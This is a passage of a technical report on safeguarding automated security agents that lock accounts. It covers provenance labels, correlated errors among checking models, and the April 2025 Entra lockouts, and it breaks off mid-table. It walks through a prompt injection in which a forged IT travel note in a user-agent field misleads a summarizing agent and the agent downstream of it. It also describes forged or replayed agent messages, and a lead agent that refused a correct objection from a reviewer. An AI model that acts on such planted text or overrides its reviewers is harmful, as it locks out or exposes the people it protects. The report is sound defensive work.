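Masking would probably do more harm in a SOC than it did to these IT agents, because the attacker's text is often the evidence. A web address that contains database commands may be the only sign of an attempted break-in. A fixed detection rule could check the original text and pass only the result to the agent, but the agent would then miss anything the rule's author had not anticipated.

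### Confused deputies and integrity levels

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its authority. A response agent that can disable any account is in a similar position. An intruder who can't disable the finance director's account may be able to trick the agent into doing it.

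The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cybersecurity agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, describes the same problem in a purchasing agent. In its scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and through it gains the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent acts under its own identity.

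Narrower permissions reduce the damage, but a response agent needs some authority to be useful. An organization can also restrict which information the agent may act on. Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model gives every program and piece of data a level of trustworthiness. In its strict form, a program may not read data from a lower level or write to data at a higher one. A response agent under these rules could not read anything that an outsider could have written, which includes much of the evidence about attacks. A more flexible version lets a program read less trustworthy data but lowers the program's own level when it does.

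Information-flow tracking applies the same idea to AI agents. Each input has a label L for its trustworthiness, and a finding takes the lowest label among the inputs behind it:

L(finding) = min(L(input 1), …, L(input n)).

Fixed code then checks the label before it allows a high-impact response. Addington's Agent-Lock, for example, requires more trustworthy evidence for such actions.

Almost every investigation reads some client-supplied text, so a single label for the whole finding would block nearly every automatic response. Labeling each claim separately is more useful but harder to get right. A language model reads all its input together, so planted text in the user-agent field can influence what the model writes about the network address. A claim's label is reliable only if fixed code or a separate model call produces the claim from trusted fields alone.

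Pasquini and colleagues also doubt that defenses based on fixed policies or expected behavior will work well for open-ended investigations, where it is hard to specify in advance what the agent should do. Locking an account is a narrower decision, so a SOC may be able to list the evidence a lockout requires.

### One log field from sign-in to response

Suppose an intruder signs in to the marketing account with a stolen password. The intruder has set the user agent string to text that looks like a note from the IT department approving the employee's trip.

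| Step | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| The identity provider logs the sign-in | The note is in the user-agent field | The same text, marked as client-supplied |
| The upstream agent writes a summary | "IT approved travel to Romania" | The same sentence, still marked as client-supplied |
| The downstream agent decides | It treats the trip as confirmed and leaves the account open | It ignores the claim and queries the travel list |

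The summary makes the false note more convincing. A careful reader of the log might notice that the note is in a field where no IT department would write, but the summary presents it as a plain statement from a trusted agent. The code audits described earlier also suggest that a downstream model is likely to accept a reassuring claim.

In the earlier example, the probability of an intruder was 50% before the travel list returned a result, and a confirmed trip would have reduced it to zero. The false note would have the same effect if the summary omitted the note's label. With the label, the probability stays at 50% until a source that the intruder cannot write to confirms or contradicts the trip. The label means only that an outsider could have written the note, which may still be true.

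The same rule protects against an attacker who tries to get someone else locked out. If a client-supplied field names another employee as the attacker, the downstream agent should not disable that employee's account based on the name alone.

A finding can keep its labels without repeating the attacker's text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that agents' records store identifiers, labels and hashes (short codes that reveal whether data has changed), with pointers to the full content. The paper recommends this to avoid the expense of storing everything, but using the same format for findings would also keep planted text from reaching the downstream agent unless that agent followed the pointer.

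### Forged messages and cascading failures

An attacker may also forge or alter the message that carries a finding. OWASP (2025) lists this among the ten main risks for AI agents as ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication. It also lists ASI08, cascading failures, in which false signals spread through automated pipelines and do more harm as they go. Signatures protect against forged reports, but a genuine report based on text an attacker planted needs labels or independent evidence.

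The Five Eyes guidance warns that attackers could alter, replay or forge messages between agents, and recommends that agents authenticate each other and check that messages are intact and recent. A replayed message can be harmful even if it was once true. For example, an attacker could resend last week's report that an employee's account was compromised after the employee has regained access. The report's signature would still be valid, so a downstream agent that doesn't check its date or identification code might lock the account again.

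In the guidance's example of a cascading failure, overloaded agents start producing false outputs, which other agents accept as true. One agent then selects a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise another agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that agents weigh the trust level of their data sources, and that organizations isolate agents and deny them write access to logs. Denying write access also helps against errors that no attacker caused, because an agent that can write to the logs may later find its own wrong conclusion there and treat it as new evidence.

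## Checking a finding before acting on it

A signature or a provenance label shows where a finding came from, but the finding can still be wrong. Before the downstream agent locks the marketing employee's account, it can run five checks on the finding. It should run the first two before the others because they need little computation and no language model.

| Check | For the sign-in from Romania | What can do it |
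|---|---|---|
| Is the finding well formed? | It names one account, one action and at least one log entry | Fixed code |
| Does the cited record exist? | The identity provider's log contains that entry | Fixed code |
| Does the record support the claim? | The entry shows a successful sign-in to this account | Fixed code for facts, a model or a person for interpretation |
| Does separate evidence agree? | The employee's badge opened an office door at the same time | A different data source |
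| Is there an innocent explanation? | No trip, VPN or approved test accounts for the sign-in | Travel and change records, or the employee |

A check that gives no answer, such as a failed search of the travel list, leaves the finding unconfirmed.

### From a valid format to real support

*Holmes* (2026) describes an agent that investigates attempts to overload cloud networks. The agent must answer in a strict format and back each key point with a word-for-word quotation from the evidence it received. A short program can check whether the answer meets both requirements.

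A finding can pass these two checks and still be false. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, had small language models classify network traffic. All 33,652 verdicts had the required format, even in conditions where at most 13% were right. The planted note about approved travel would also pass, because those words are in the log.

Checking whether a record supports a claim is harder, and language models often skip this step. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved logs of AI agents in a simulated bank. When an agent made a transfer, it listed the inputs it had relied on using short codes such as "in-3". Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to work out which earlier records the agent had cited.

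The researchers sometimes withheld the table that links each code to a record. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer without it, so the only justified response was to say the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Declined to answer, no table | Unsupported answer, no table | Unsupported but right | Supported and right, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 26 | 22 | 24 |

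An ordinary accuracy test would have counted Sonnet's 22 lucky guesses as correct. Checking whether the models agreed would not have exposed them either, since both gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases.

A simple program that matched text and looked up the codes was correct in all 64 cases, with or without the table. Without the table, it correctly gave no answer in the 28 cases that required one. Each model got 15 of the 64 cases wrong even with the table. Fixed code is therefore better than a model at checking facts that a lookup can settle.

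For the marketing account, such code could fetch the cited entry from the original log and compare the username, time and result of the sign-in with those in the finding. This would catch a finding that cites 286 failed sign-ins as proof of a compromise. The code could not determine whether the person who signed in was the employee, because that isn't in the log.

### Two signals or one signal read twice

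Independent evidence can turn a weak finding into a strong one. Suppose one account in 1,000 is compromised, so the odds of a compromise are 1 to 999. A signal that is 100 times as likely on a compromised account as on an uncompromised one raises the odds to 100 to 999, which is a probability of 100/1,099, or about 9%. A second, independent signal of the same strength raises the odds to 10,000 to 999, or about 91%.

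If the second agent only rereads the log that the first one used, it may catch a misreading. But if the first agent read the log correctly, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 9%. A downstream agent that multiplied the odds by 100 twice would arrive at 91%, which is above the 83% threshold for disabling the critical service account in the earlier example. At the true probability of 9%, disabling the account would have an expected value of about −445 units.

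Most pairs of agents fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second comes from the tendency to fail on the same cases. The next table applies the formula to two invented agents. Each flags every compromised account and 1% of harmless ones, so a report from either agent alone multiplies the odds of compromise by 100.

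| Correlation between false alarms | Harmless accounts both flag, per 100,000 | Probability of a compromise when both report one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 109 | 48% |
| 0.26 | 267 | 27% |
| 0.36 | 366 | 21% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the agents' false alarms removes nearly half of the apparent certainty. When each agent rarely raises a false alarm, agents very rarely raise one together by chance, so almost all shared false alarms come from the correlation.

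### How often language models share mistakes

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims from five datasets, reading the models' judgments from both their text and their internal activity. With one method of reading internal activity, they measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

Mixing families barely changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. These models made many errors, so much of the overlap would have occurred by chance. For the rarer false alarms in the table, a drop from 0.36 to 0.26 would matter more, cutting shared false alarms by 27%. But the probability of a compromise would still be only 27%, compared with 91% for independent agents.

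The share of false claims that two agents had in common ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair. A security operations center should therefore measure this overlap for the two agents it plans to use instead of assuming that agents from different vendors make different mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their text answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

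Other research suggests that using better models does not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that this rate was 87% for legal questions. On those questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

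Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. This gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

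Averages over pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails on the same case, when neither voting nor choosing among their answers can give a correct one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that pairwise correlation underestimated these joint failures by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 in some domains.

None of these tests used security alerts, but ALERT-BENCH shows a similar pattern. Its five basic approaches all missed the same 26 of 225 attacks, compared with about 9 expected if each had missed attacks independently at its measured rate. The approaches ran on the same model, and some attacks may have been harder to recognize.

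### Evidence that the tools cannot change

Tools can also agree because the same fault or attacker has corrupted several of them. Zhang's models take reports from four programs that classify network traffic as input. Zhang made one, two or three of the programs give the same wrong answer, then compared several ways of reaching a verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when the same programs stayed corrupted for a whole block of traffic.

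| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71% | 31% | 0% |
| Language model (Qwen2.5-7B) alone | 100% | 72% | 29% | 7% |
| Same model with a separate check | 100% | 100% | 91% | 87% |
| Fixed rule with a separate check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The separate check compared the raw traffic measurements with known examples of each kind of attack, which the corrupted programs could not change. Without this check, the models mostly relied on how many tools agreed, and they cited that number in 95% of their explanations for accepting the false answer.

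In the main test, the check alone was always right, so these results show what an ideal check can do. Zhang then mislabeled 5% to 30% of the known examples, and the check's accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%. When no tools were corrupted, the system's accuracy fell too, because a faulty check could overrule four correct programs. Counting the check as one extra vote worked better in that case.

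A travel list can do the same harm in a SOC. If it always overrides the other evidence, an outdated entry can keep a compromised account open. A company needs to measure the list's error rate as it does the upstream agent's. Zhang tested only small models on traffic recorded in a laboratory in 2017, so larger models may weigh conflicting tool results better.

### Travel, tests and approved maintenance

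The last check is for an innocent explanation of what the records show. Microsoft's guidance on risky accounts describes two kinds of harmless case. In a false positive, the reported risk did not exist. In a benign positive, the suspicious activity took place but was not malicious, as in a known penetration test, where a company pays specialists to attack its systems. A lockout is unnecessary in both cases, but only the false positive is a detection error.

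Microsoft's *How To* guide on investigating risk recommends building a database of known travelers and checking sign-ins against it. It also recommends registering the company's VPN addresses so that they do not trigger alerts.

Several signals can have the same innocent explanation. Suppose one case in 1,000 is an intrusion, and an unfamiliar country and an unfamiliar device each appear in every intrusion and in 1% of harmless cases. If the two signals were independent in harmless cases, seeing both would mean a 91% chance of an intruder. But if half of the harmless cases with each signal come from employees travelling with a new laptop, who produce both signals, the chance is only about 17%.

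Travel and equipment records can resolve this. If they rule out a trip with a new laptop, the chance rises to about 98%. If they confirm one, the two signals no longer count as evidence, and the chance falls back to about 0.1%. In this example, one lookup is far more useful than another agent's opinion about the same two signals.

An automated response system can check a finding about a service account against the record of approved changes. A planned credential replacement can look like an attack because a program suddenly signs in with a new key. The record should match the account, the action and the time, since an intruder might act during a maintenance window to blend in. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding account roles, approved maintenance and change records to AIDA's searches, but they have not tested this.

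### Self-review and separate review

A SOC could also ask the upstream agent to check its own finding, but the two approaches that did this in ALERT-BENCH introduced more errors than they corrected.

| Approach | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correct verdicts made wrong | F1 before → after | Precision before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | 0.665 → 0.550 | 94% → 63% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | 0.669 → 0.371 | 88% → 49% |

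The pre-review precision figures are calculated from the published counts. Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. It retrieved no new record in 74 of its 95 reversals, so it was usually reinterpreting the same evidence. Chain-of-Verification dismissed many attacks it had first recognized, and the number it caught fell from 121 to 67.

AIDA separates the investigation from the review. It has four roles:

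| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Strategist | Chooses the searches, then commits to a proposed verdict and cites evidence for it |
| Executor | Runs the searches; this is an ordinary program without a language model |
| Adversary | Looks for contradictions or missing evidence without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning |
| Judge | Weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence, then decides or orders another round |

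All four use the shared ledger described earlier. The Executor notes whether each search found records, found none or failed. The Strategist can make five searches per round, and the Judge must decide by the third round.

AIDA also sets a higher standard for closing an alert than for escalating it. Escalating requires concrete evidence of an attack, while closing requires either evidence of an innocent cause or a search thorough enough to justify it, so an empty search result is not enough. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

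On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA reached an F1 of 0.958 and missed 3.1% of attacks, compared with 0.744 and 40.4% for Direct-Prompt. To find out which roles mattered, Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA without some of them on a sample of 300 alerts. The counts below are calculated from their rates.

| Roles that reach the verdict | Attacks caught (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 50 | 5 | 0.917 |
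| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 0.895 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 0.952 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system, so separate review cannot explain most of the improvement in recall. The Strategist's instructions probably explain more of it. The Strategist is told that dismissal is the riskier decision and that a scanning alert may be the only evidence of the scan. Nearly all the attacks in ALERT-BENCH are scans of this kind, and the researchers had tuned the instructions using other alerts from the same scenario. The gain may therefore be smaller for stolen accounts, although AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attacks in a second scenario that included password cracking and data theft.

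Separate review reduced false alarms. Across the full sample, the Judge's 31 corrections cut them from 43 to 12. If 1% of alerts were attacks, this would raise precision from about 19% to 45%. However, the Adversary should not make the final decision, because when it did, there were more false alarms than with no review at all.

How well the arrangement works also depends on the model. AIDA reached an F1 of 0.952 on the 300 alerts with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, but only 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B.

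A reviewer also needs the power to stop an action. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which an analyst agent noticed that the lead agent had isolated the wrong machine. The analyst objected and named the right one, but the lead refused to change the target, and the mistake was not corrected.

### Verifying each claim separately

AIDA reviews a whole verdict. Liu and Gao tested a narrower review, in which a separate call to the model checks each claim in the evidence before the model reaches a verdict. In their code audits, this call compared every note from the analysis program with the code. The auditing model then received the confirmed notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicted.

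The researchers fixed the method in advance and ran it once on 300 new pairs of functions. When the notes contained false assurances, the method raised DeepSeek-chat's detection of vulnerabilities from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), and accuracy with true notes did not change. The method's value for Qwen-plus is uncertain, because detection rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances but fell by 5 points with true notes, and neither change was statistically significant.

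Simpler remedies were less reliable. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points on the functions the researchers had used to choose that wording. On new functions, the gain was 7 points, which was not significant. Removing all assurances lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true. In a development test, showing the model which claims were false raised detection by 13 points, while deleting them without telling it raised detection by 6.

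In a security operations center, if booking records contradict a claim that an employee is traveling, the downstream agent should receive that result explicitly. Otherwise it may infer the trip again from other clues.

### A standard for lockouts

AIDA's lower standard for escalation makes sense because a wrong escalation wastes only some of an analyst's time. The earlier comparison of cutoffs showed that a standard good enough for opening investigations can be too weak for disabling accounts, so a SOC needs a separate standard for disabling them.

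Agents do not reliably apply a strict standard themselves. Barnes found that in the OpenSec simulations, GPT-5.2 looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its actions. It typically took its first action at step 4 of 15, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took wrong actions in the fewest incidents, waited until about step 11. Fixed code could enforce this lookup by refusing to lock an account without a trusted record about that account.

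A strict standard delays the response, but automated checks keep the delay short. AIDA's whole investigation, including the check, took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. If damage builds up evenly over 29 minutes, 0.7 of the 100 units at stake are lost during that delay. On the full sample, the Judge approved every true escalation and 12 of the 43 false ones, or 28%. The next table applies the earlier formula to those rates for a finding with an 80% chance of being true.

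| Account | Act now | Check with a separate Judge first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user (C = 10) | 78.0 | 78.9 |
| Critical service account (C = 500) | −20.0 | 51.5 |

For the ordinary account, this check is worthwhile whenever the finding is less than about 91% certain. With the slower, less accurate reviewer in the earlier example, that limit was 11%. The result depends on only 43 false alarms from one scenario, and a judge that shared more of the upstream agent's mistakes would do worse. Even so, the result suggests that the SOC should run a quick automated check before most lockouts. For a critical service account, the SOC should also require evidence from a second source and a search of the change records.

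### How Microsoft validates automatic lockouts

Microsoft's Defender security products already disable accounts automatically, through a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, the feature first combines signals from devices, identities, email and cloud applications into one incident. It then identifies the accounts and machines the attacker controls, and disables or contains them.

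Combining alerts from different security products can provide separate evidence, which two agents reading the same log do not. Alerts about a malicious email and an unusual process on a laptop come from different records, so one faulty log is less likely to produce both. The alerts can still share an innocent cause, such as a penetration test.

Microsoft tests new detectors in audit mode, where a detector normally records what it would have done without doing it. Microsoft then gradually releases the detectors that meet the quality requirements to customers, and experts continue to review their actions. This lets Microsoft find many false alarms before they lock anyone out.

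Microsoft reports a confidence of at least 99% for containment actions, based on production data. It defines confidence as the detector's precision, "measured by signal-to-noise ratio". If this is the ratio of true to false detections, 99% means at least 99 true detections for each false one. Meeting this demanding standard from starting odds of 1 to 999 would require evidence that multiplies the odds by almost 99,000, about ten times as much as the two independent signals in the earlier example.

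Microsoft doesn't say how many actions the figure covers, so the number of wrongly disabled accounts could be small or large. If 1% of 10,000 lockouts were wrong, 100 people would be affected. Microsoft also doesn't report recall, and a detector can reach 99% precision by acting only on the most obvious attacks and leaving the rest to other defenses.

It is also unclear what Microsoft counts as a correct detection. It classifies detections using machine-learning outputs, correlation across products and expert judgment. If the same correlation both triggers an action and helps to label it correct, some errors may go unnoticed. Microsoft does not specify whether it counts a lockout during an approved penetration test as correct, or an incident in which the attack was real but the feature disabled the wrong account. The published description cites no outside audit.

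The precision figure may not hold at every company, because base rates differ. A customer could check its own lockouts, but even if all of them were correct, it would need to check 299 to be 95% confident that precision is at least 99%.

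## Limiting the damage of a wrong lockout

Even a detector that meets Microsoft's 99% standard for containment will sometimes lock out the wrong person. The harm depends on how many accounts it locks, how much access each user loses and how long the lockout lasts, all of which a company can limit in advance. In April 2025, false alerts from Microsoft's identity service locked out employees at many companies in one weekend. The incident shows which limits would have helped.

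### The Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025

Entra ID gives each user a risk level, and each customer writes sign-in rules, called Conditional Access policies, that set the response to each level. Microsoft's risk detection therefore corresponds to the upstream agent, and the customer's policy to the downstream one. That weekend, alerts about leaked passwords raised many users' risk to high, and customers' policies blocked those users.

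| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, April 18 | Microsoft discovers that it has been storing some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs |
| Saturday, April 19, 05:01 UTC | A new application, MACE Credential Revocation, cancels the refresh tokens of the technology writer Tony Redmond, whose account Entra ID then blocks |
| April 19 | Administrators report mass lockouts on Reddit, and many suspect MACE |
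| Sunday, April 20, 04:00 to 09:00 UTC | The period in which, according to Microsoft's notice to customers, the false alerts went out |

The alerts looked wrong from the start, because BleepingComputer's first report, which Wancore reproduces, described affected accounts with unique passwords, a second sign-in factor and no suspicious activity. One administrator said about a third of their company's accounts were locked, and a security provider received more than 20,000 notifications overnight. Even people who sign in without a password lost access, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025).

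Administrators suspected MACE, which checks for leaked credentials, because it had appeared in their systems just before the alerts. A Microsoft support engineer reportedly told one customer that the MACE rollout was the cause. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) reports that another customer heard a regional outage was to blame. Microsoft instead said in its notice that its staff had found the stored tokens and invalidated them as a precaution, which accidentally generated the alerts. Microsoft said it had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

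Redmond's logs, published in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), suggest that the MACE and token explanations are both partly right. The logs list MACE as the application that cancelled the tokens, so Microsoft may have used it to invalidate them, although the notice does not mention MACE. BleepingComputer (2025) reported that Microsoft had promised affected customers a full review.

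The dates also conflict, since Redmond's tokens were gone almost a day before Microsoft's stated period began. The simplest explanation is that the notice has the right hours but the wrong date, because 05:01 falls between 04:00 and 09:00.

The next table estimates what each safeguard would have done.

| Safeguard | Likely effect in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| A password change instead of a block | Most users could have restored their own access |
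| A time limit on the block | Little, unless the false risk level expired too |
| Emergency accounts | Administrators could have kept working, but other users would have stayed locked out |
| A halt after a burst of alerts | Most lockouts prevented at companies with many alerts |
| A requirement for a second signal | Most lockouts prevented, because there were no suspicious sign-ins |
| A higher risk threshold | None, because the alerts had already raised users to the highest level |
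| A tested way to undo lockouts in bulk | Shorter lockouts |

If a password really has leaked, requiring a second signal before a lockout is risky, because that signal may be the intruder's first sign-in. Waiting is less risky for a company whose users all have a strong second factor.

### The mildest response that stops the attack

The same false alert could interrupt a user briefly or lock them out for a weekend, depending on how their company responds. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* lists three responses to a risky user: require a password change, block the user until someone has dealt with the risk, or let Entra ID choose a remedy based on the threat and the user's sign-in method. The last option came out of preview in June 2026, according to Entra Diff's *Identity Protection Policies* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

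Microsoft recommends the last option for high-risk users. CISA's baseline for US federal agencies instead requires blocking them until an administrator acts. Blocking is safer against an intruder who can complete the password change, but it means an administrator must deal with every false alert. A user covered by both kinds of policy may still be blocked.

Two actions in Microsoft's Defender products show how a response can be narrower than disabling an account.

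| | Contain user | Disable user |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | On company devices that Defender for Endpoint protects | In the company's directory, Entra ID or both |
| What it restricts | The account's access to those devices, their files and network connections | The whole account |
| What it leaves | The account itself, and normal business communication where possible | Only access that existing tokens still allow |

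Microsoft designed containment to stop an attacker from spreading between machines or encrypting files over the network. It would be a suitable response to a ransomware attack that uses the marketing employee's account, but it would probably do little against an intruder who uses their own laptop to read the merger files in a cloud service, where the account still works.

Responses can also target a single device. Entra Diff reports that if an attacker has registered a device to a user's account, Entra ID can disable the device and cancel the user's sessions. The user then signs in again from a trusted device and keeps the account.

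AWS takes a similar approach to access keys that customers accidentally publish, for example in public code. It attaches a policy that denies actions an attacker could use to create resources or reach data, but leaves the key active so the customer's programs can keep running. It then opens a support case and asks the customer to replace the key.

A partial restriction works only if its author has anticipated what the attacker will do. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) describes how AWS had to expand the list of actions its quarantine policy blocks in 2024. Until then, an attacker with a quarantined key could still have tried the added actions.

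### Lockouts that expire

A time limit caps the harm of a wrong lockout that nobody notices. The University of Idaho locks an account's second factor for 15 minutes after three refused sign-in requests, according to its document *What are the Microsoft Entra MFA account lockout settings?*. A block a user places on their own account lasts 90 days unless an administrator removes it.

In the earlier example of 100 wrong lockouts in one morning, the company lost 505 working hours. If every lockout had expired after two hours, the company would have lost 181. The help desk restores ten accounts an hour, so it would have restored 20 before the lockouts expired, and the other 80 would have reopened automatically.

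A lockout that expires after two hours would also restore an intruder's access. The time limit should therefore be longer than an investigation normally takes, including on nights and weekends. A safer design requires a password change and a second-factor check before restoring full access. Service accounts cannot complete a second-factor check, so when their lockout ends, the system could restrict them to their usual server.

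The time limit also has to apply to the finding that caused the lockout. Entra ID checks the risk level at each sign-in, so a user whose risk level was still high when the block expired would be blocked again.

### Emergency accounts and exclusions

A mass lockout is hardest to reverse if it includes the administrators. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts with full administrative rights, exempt from every policy that could block them. They are not assigned to any one person, and they use a different sign-in method from ordinary administrator accounts, such as a physical security key kept in a fireproof safe. Every use should trigger an alert, and staff should test the accounts at least every 90 days.

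An intruder who obtains the key to an emergency account has full control, and automated responses will not stop them. The alert on each sign-in is therefore essential. Almost nobody has a reason to use these accounts, so nearly every unexpected sign-in deserves an investigation, and the alert does not have the base-rate problem of ordinary alerts.

Automatic attack disruption, the Defender feature that contains and disables accounts, also lets customers exclude other users, device groups and network addresses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because it weakens protection against serious attacks. Excluding a device group also affects automated investigation of its devices.

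Using the earlier figures for the critical service account, disabling it when an intrusion is 95% likely has an expected value of 70 units, which is lost if the account is excluded. If an intruder could do 5,000 units of damage with that account instead of 100, the loss would be 4,725 units. The accounts that companies most want to exclude, such as those of executives and administrators, are often the ones an attacker could do the most damage with.

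Some exclusions are accidental. CISA warns that new applications, unmanaged devices and changing network addresses can fall outside a policy without anyone noticing. Conditional Access policies for users also don't cover programs' own identities, so a company that relies on those policies may have no automatic response to a stolen service credential.

An exclusion does less harm if it rules out only the most disruptive action. The payroll account could be exempt from automatic disablement but still be restricted to one server, with an immediate alert to an analyst.

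### Caps and halts

A cap limits how many accounts an agent can lock in a given period. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts and a batch of false findings leads the agent to lock 330 of them, about the share that one administrator reported in April 2025. If the help desk restores ten accounts an hour without a break, the last user waits 33 hours, and users lose about 5,500 hours of access in total. If the agent has to stop after ten lockouts, the total is 5.5 hours.

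Identity systems already use such limits for deletions. Microsoft's Entra Connect copies changes from a company's own directory to Entra ID. If an update would delete more than 500 objects, Entra Connect stops before deleting any, according to Microsoft. Okta, another identity provider, by default pauses an import that would remove more than 20% of users' assignments to applications, according to its *Import safeguards*. An administrator then resumes or cancels the import, as Okta's *Resolve import safeguard warnings on the Import Monitoring dashboard* describes.

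A fixed limit suits only some companies, since a limit of 500 accounts would never stop anything at a company with 400. A percentage limit adjusts to company size, but it can stop legitimate changes. An Okta customer who posts as 9up76 was removing a large group of departing users when Okta paused all the company's imports, because the change affected 120 of 173 assignments. At least 20 more users still had to lose their access.

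Halting automated lockouts in the middle of an attack can do more harm than delaying a deletion. If an intruder controls 30 accounts, a limit of ten lockouts leaves 20 open until someone answers the alert. In an attack that Microsoft described in 2023, the attackers switched to other compromised accounts later the same day, and Defender contained those as well. A strict limit could have stopped Defender from containing the second group. An attacker could also use up the limit by staging failed sign-ins on innocent employees' accounts before using the stolen one.

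A separate limit for each detector reduces these problems. If the leaked-password detector suddenly flags a third of the company, the agent can stop locking accounts based on that detector and still lock them on other evidence. During the halt, it can also switch to a milder response, such as an extra sign-in check, which would slow a real intruder while barely inconveniencing everyone else.

The limit also has to be applied by someone who can see alerts across many organizations. MACE affected only one account in Redmond's organization, so no local cap would have helped. Microsoft could see the alerts across all its customers, and the security provider that received 20,000 notifications could see many of them. A company that buys its findings from a vendor should therefore ask whether the vendor halts a detector when its alerts suddenly increase across many customers.

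### Undoing a lockout

Microsoft lets an administrator release a contained user or re-enable a disabled one from the incident page, but warns that releasing an account too early can let the attacker resume. The page that lists past actions does not show each account's current status, which appears in a newer view still in preview.

A company should test the whole process before it needs it. Defender disables both copies of an account that exists in a local directory and in Entra ID, so the test should confirm that the user can sign in to both again. The test should also confirm that nothing reverses a correct lockout. Microsoft gives the example of a program that regularly checks that all active employees have enabled accounts, which could re-enable an account that Defender disabled during an attack.

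After a batch of false alerts, restoring accounts quickly conflicts with checking them carefully. Microsoft publishes a script that dismisses the risk for every flagged user in a company. In April 2025 it would have quickly restored access for many people, but it would also have cleared any account that an intruder had taken over. Dismissing the risk doesn't change the password, so a leaked password would still work.

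Petri recommends checking when each user's risk level last changed and clearing only the users the incident affected. The date in Microsoft's notice would have made this harder, because an administrator who cleared only the alerts from April 20 would probably have missed accounts like Redmond's. Comparing the alerts with the time MACE first appeared in the company's own logs would have been more reliable.

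Users also need a way to recover without an administrator. Redmond regained access by resetting the password through the self-service page, as any employee could. This requires a second factor the user has already registered. Someone without one has to contact the help desk, which can issue a temporary password. Signing in from a familiar place or device can also clear a block if Entra ID then rates the sign-in as safe.

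An easy recovery route can also help the intruder. Microsoft planned to tighten self-service password resets in September 2026 by relying on registered authentication methods. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Allows Users to Change Passwords Without Knowing Their Old Password*, the service could previously fall back on contact details in the directory, which an attacker might have changed.

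When many accounts are locked at once, the company may have to restore access before it knows the cause. On the Monday after the lockouts, SANS Internet Storm Center's *SANS Stormcast Monday, April 21st* (2025) advised companies to take the alerts seriously but find a workaround, since few could operate with a third of their users locked out. Requiring a new password and a second factor from each returning user would have let companies restore access while still treating the alerts as real.

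### How Agent-Lock checks an action

Addington's Agent-Lock puts several of these safeguards into one layer of fixed code between a language-model agent and the tools that carry out its actions. It treats the agent as untrusted, so the agent can only propose actions. The table follows a proposal to lock the marketing account through the full design, as Addington describes it.

| Step | What Agent-Lock does | For the marketing account |
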